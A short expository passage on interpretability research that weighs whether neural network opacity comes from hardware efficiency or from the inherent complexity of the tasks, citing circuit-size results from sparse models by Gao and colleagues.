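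If legible training never reaches useful sizes, the prospects for readable models will depend on the reason. Current chips multiply full matrices very quickly and gain little from zeros scattered through them. If that is the main obstacle, models are opaque because opaque ones are more efficient to train, and different hardware or training methods could change this. Gao and colleagues also raise a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The opacity would then come from what the models have to learn, and replacing the transformer with another design would not remove it.

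Researchers could begin to distinguish between these explanations by measuring whether the circuit for a fixed task stays small as sparse models become more capable, regardless of how much compute the models need. So far, larger sparse models have had smaller circuits at the same level of ability, which favours the explanation based on compute. But the tasks were as simple as closing a quotation mark, and the pessimistic explanation is about much harder tasks.
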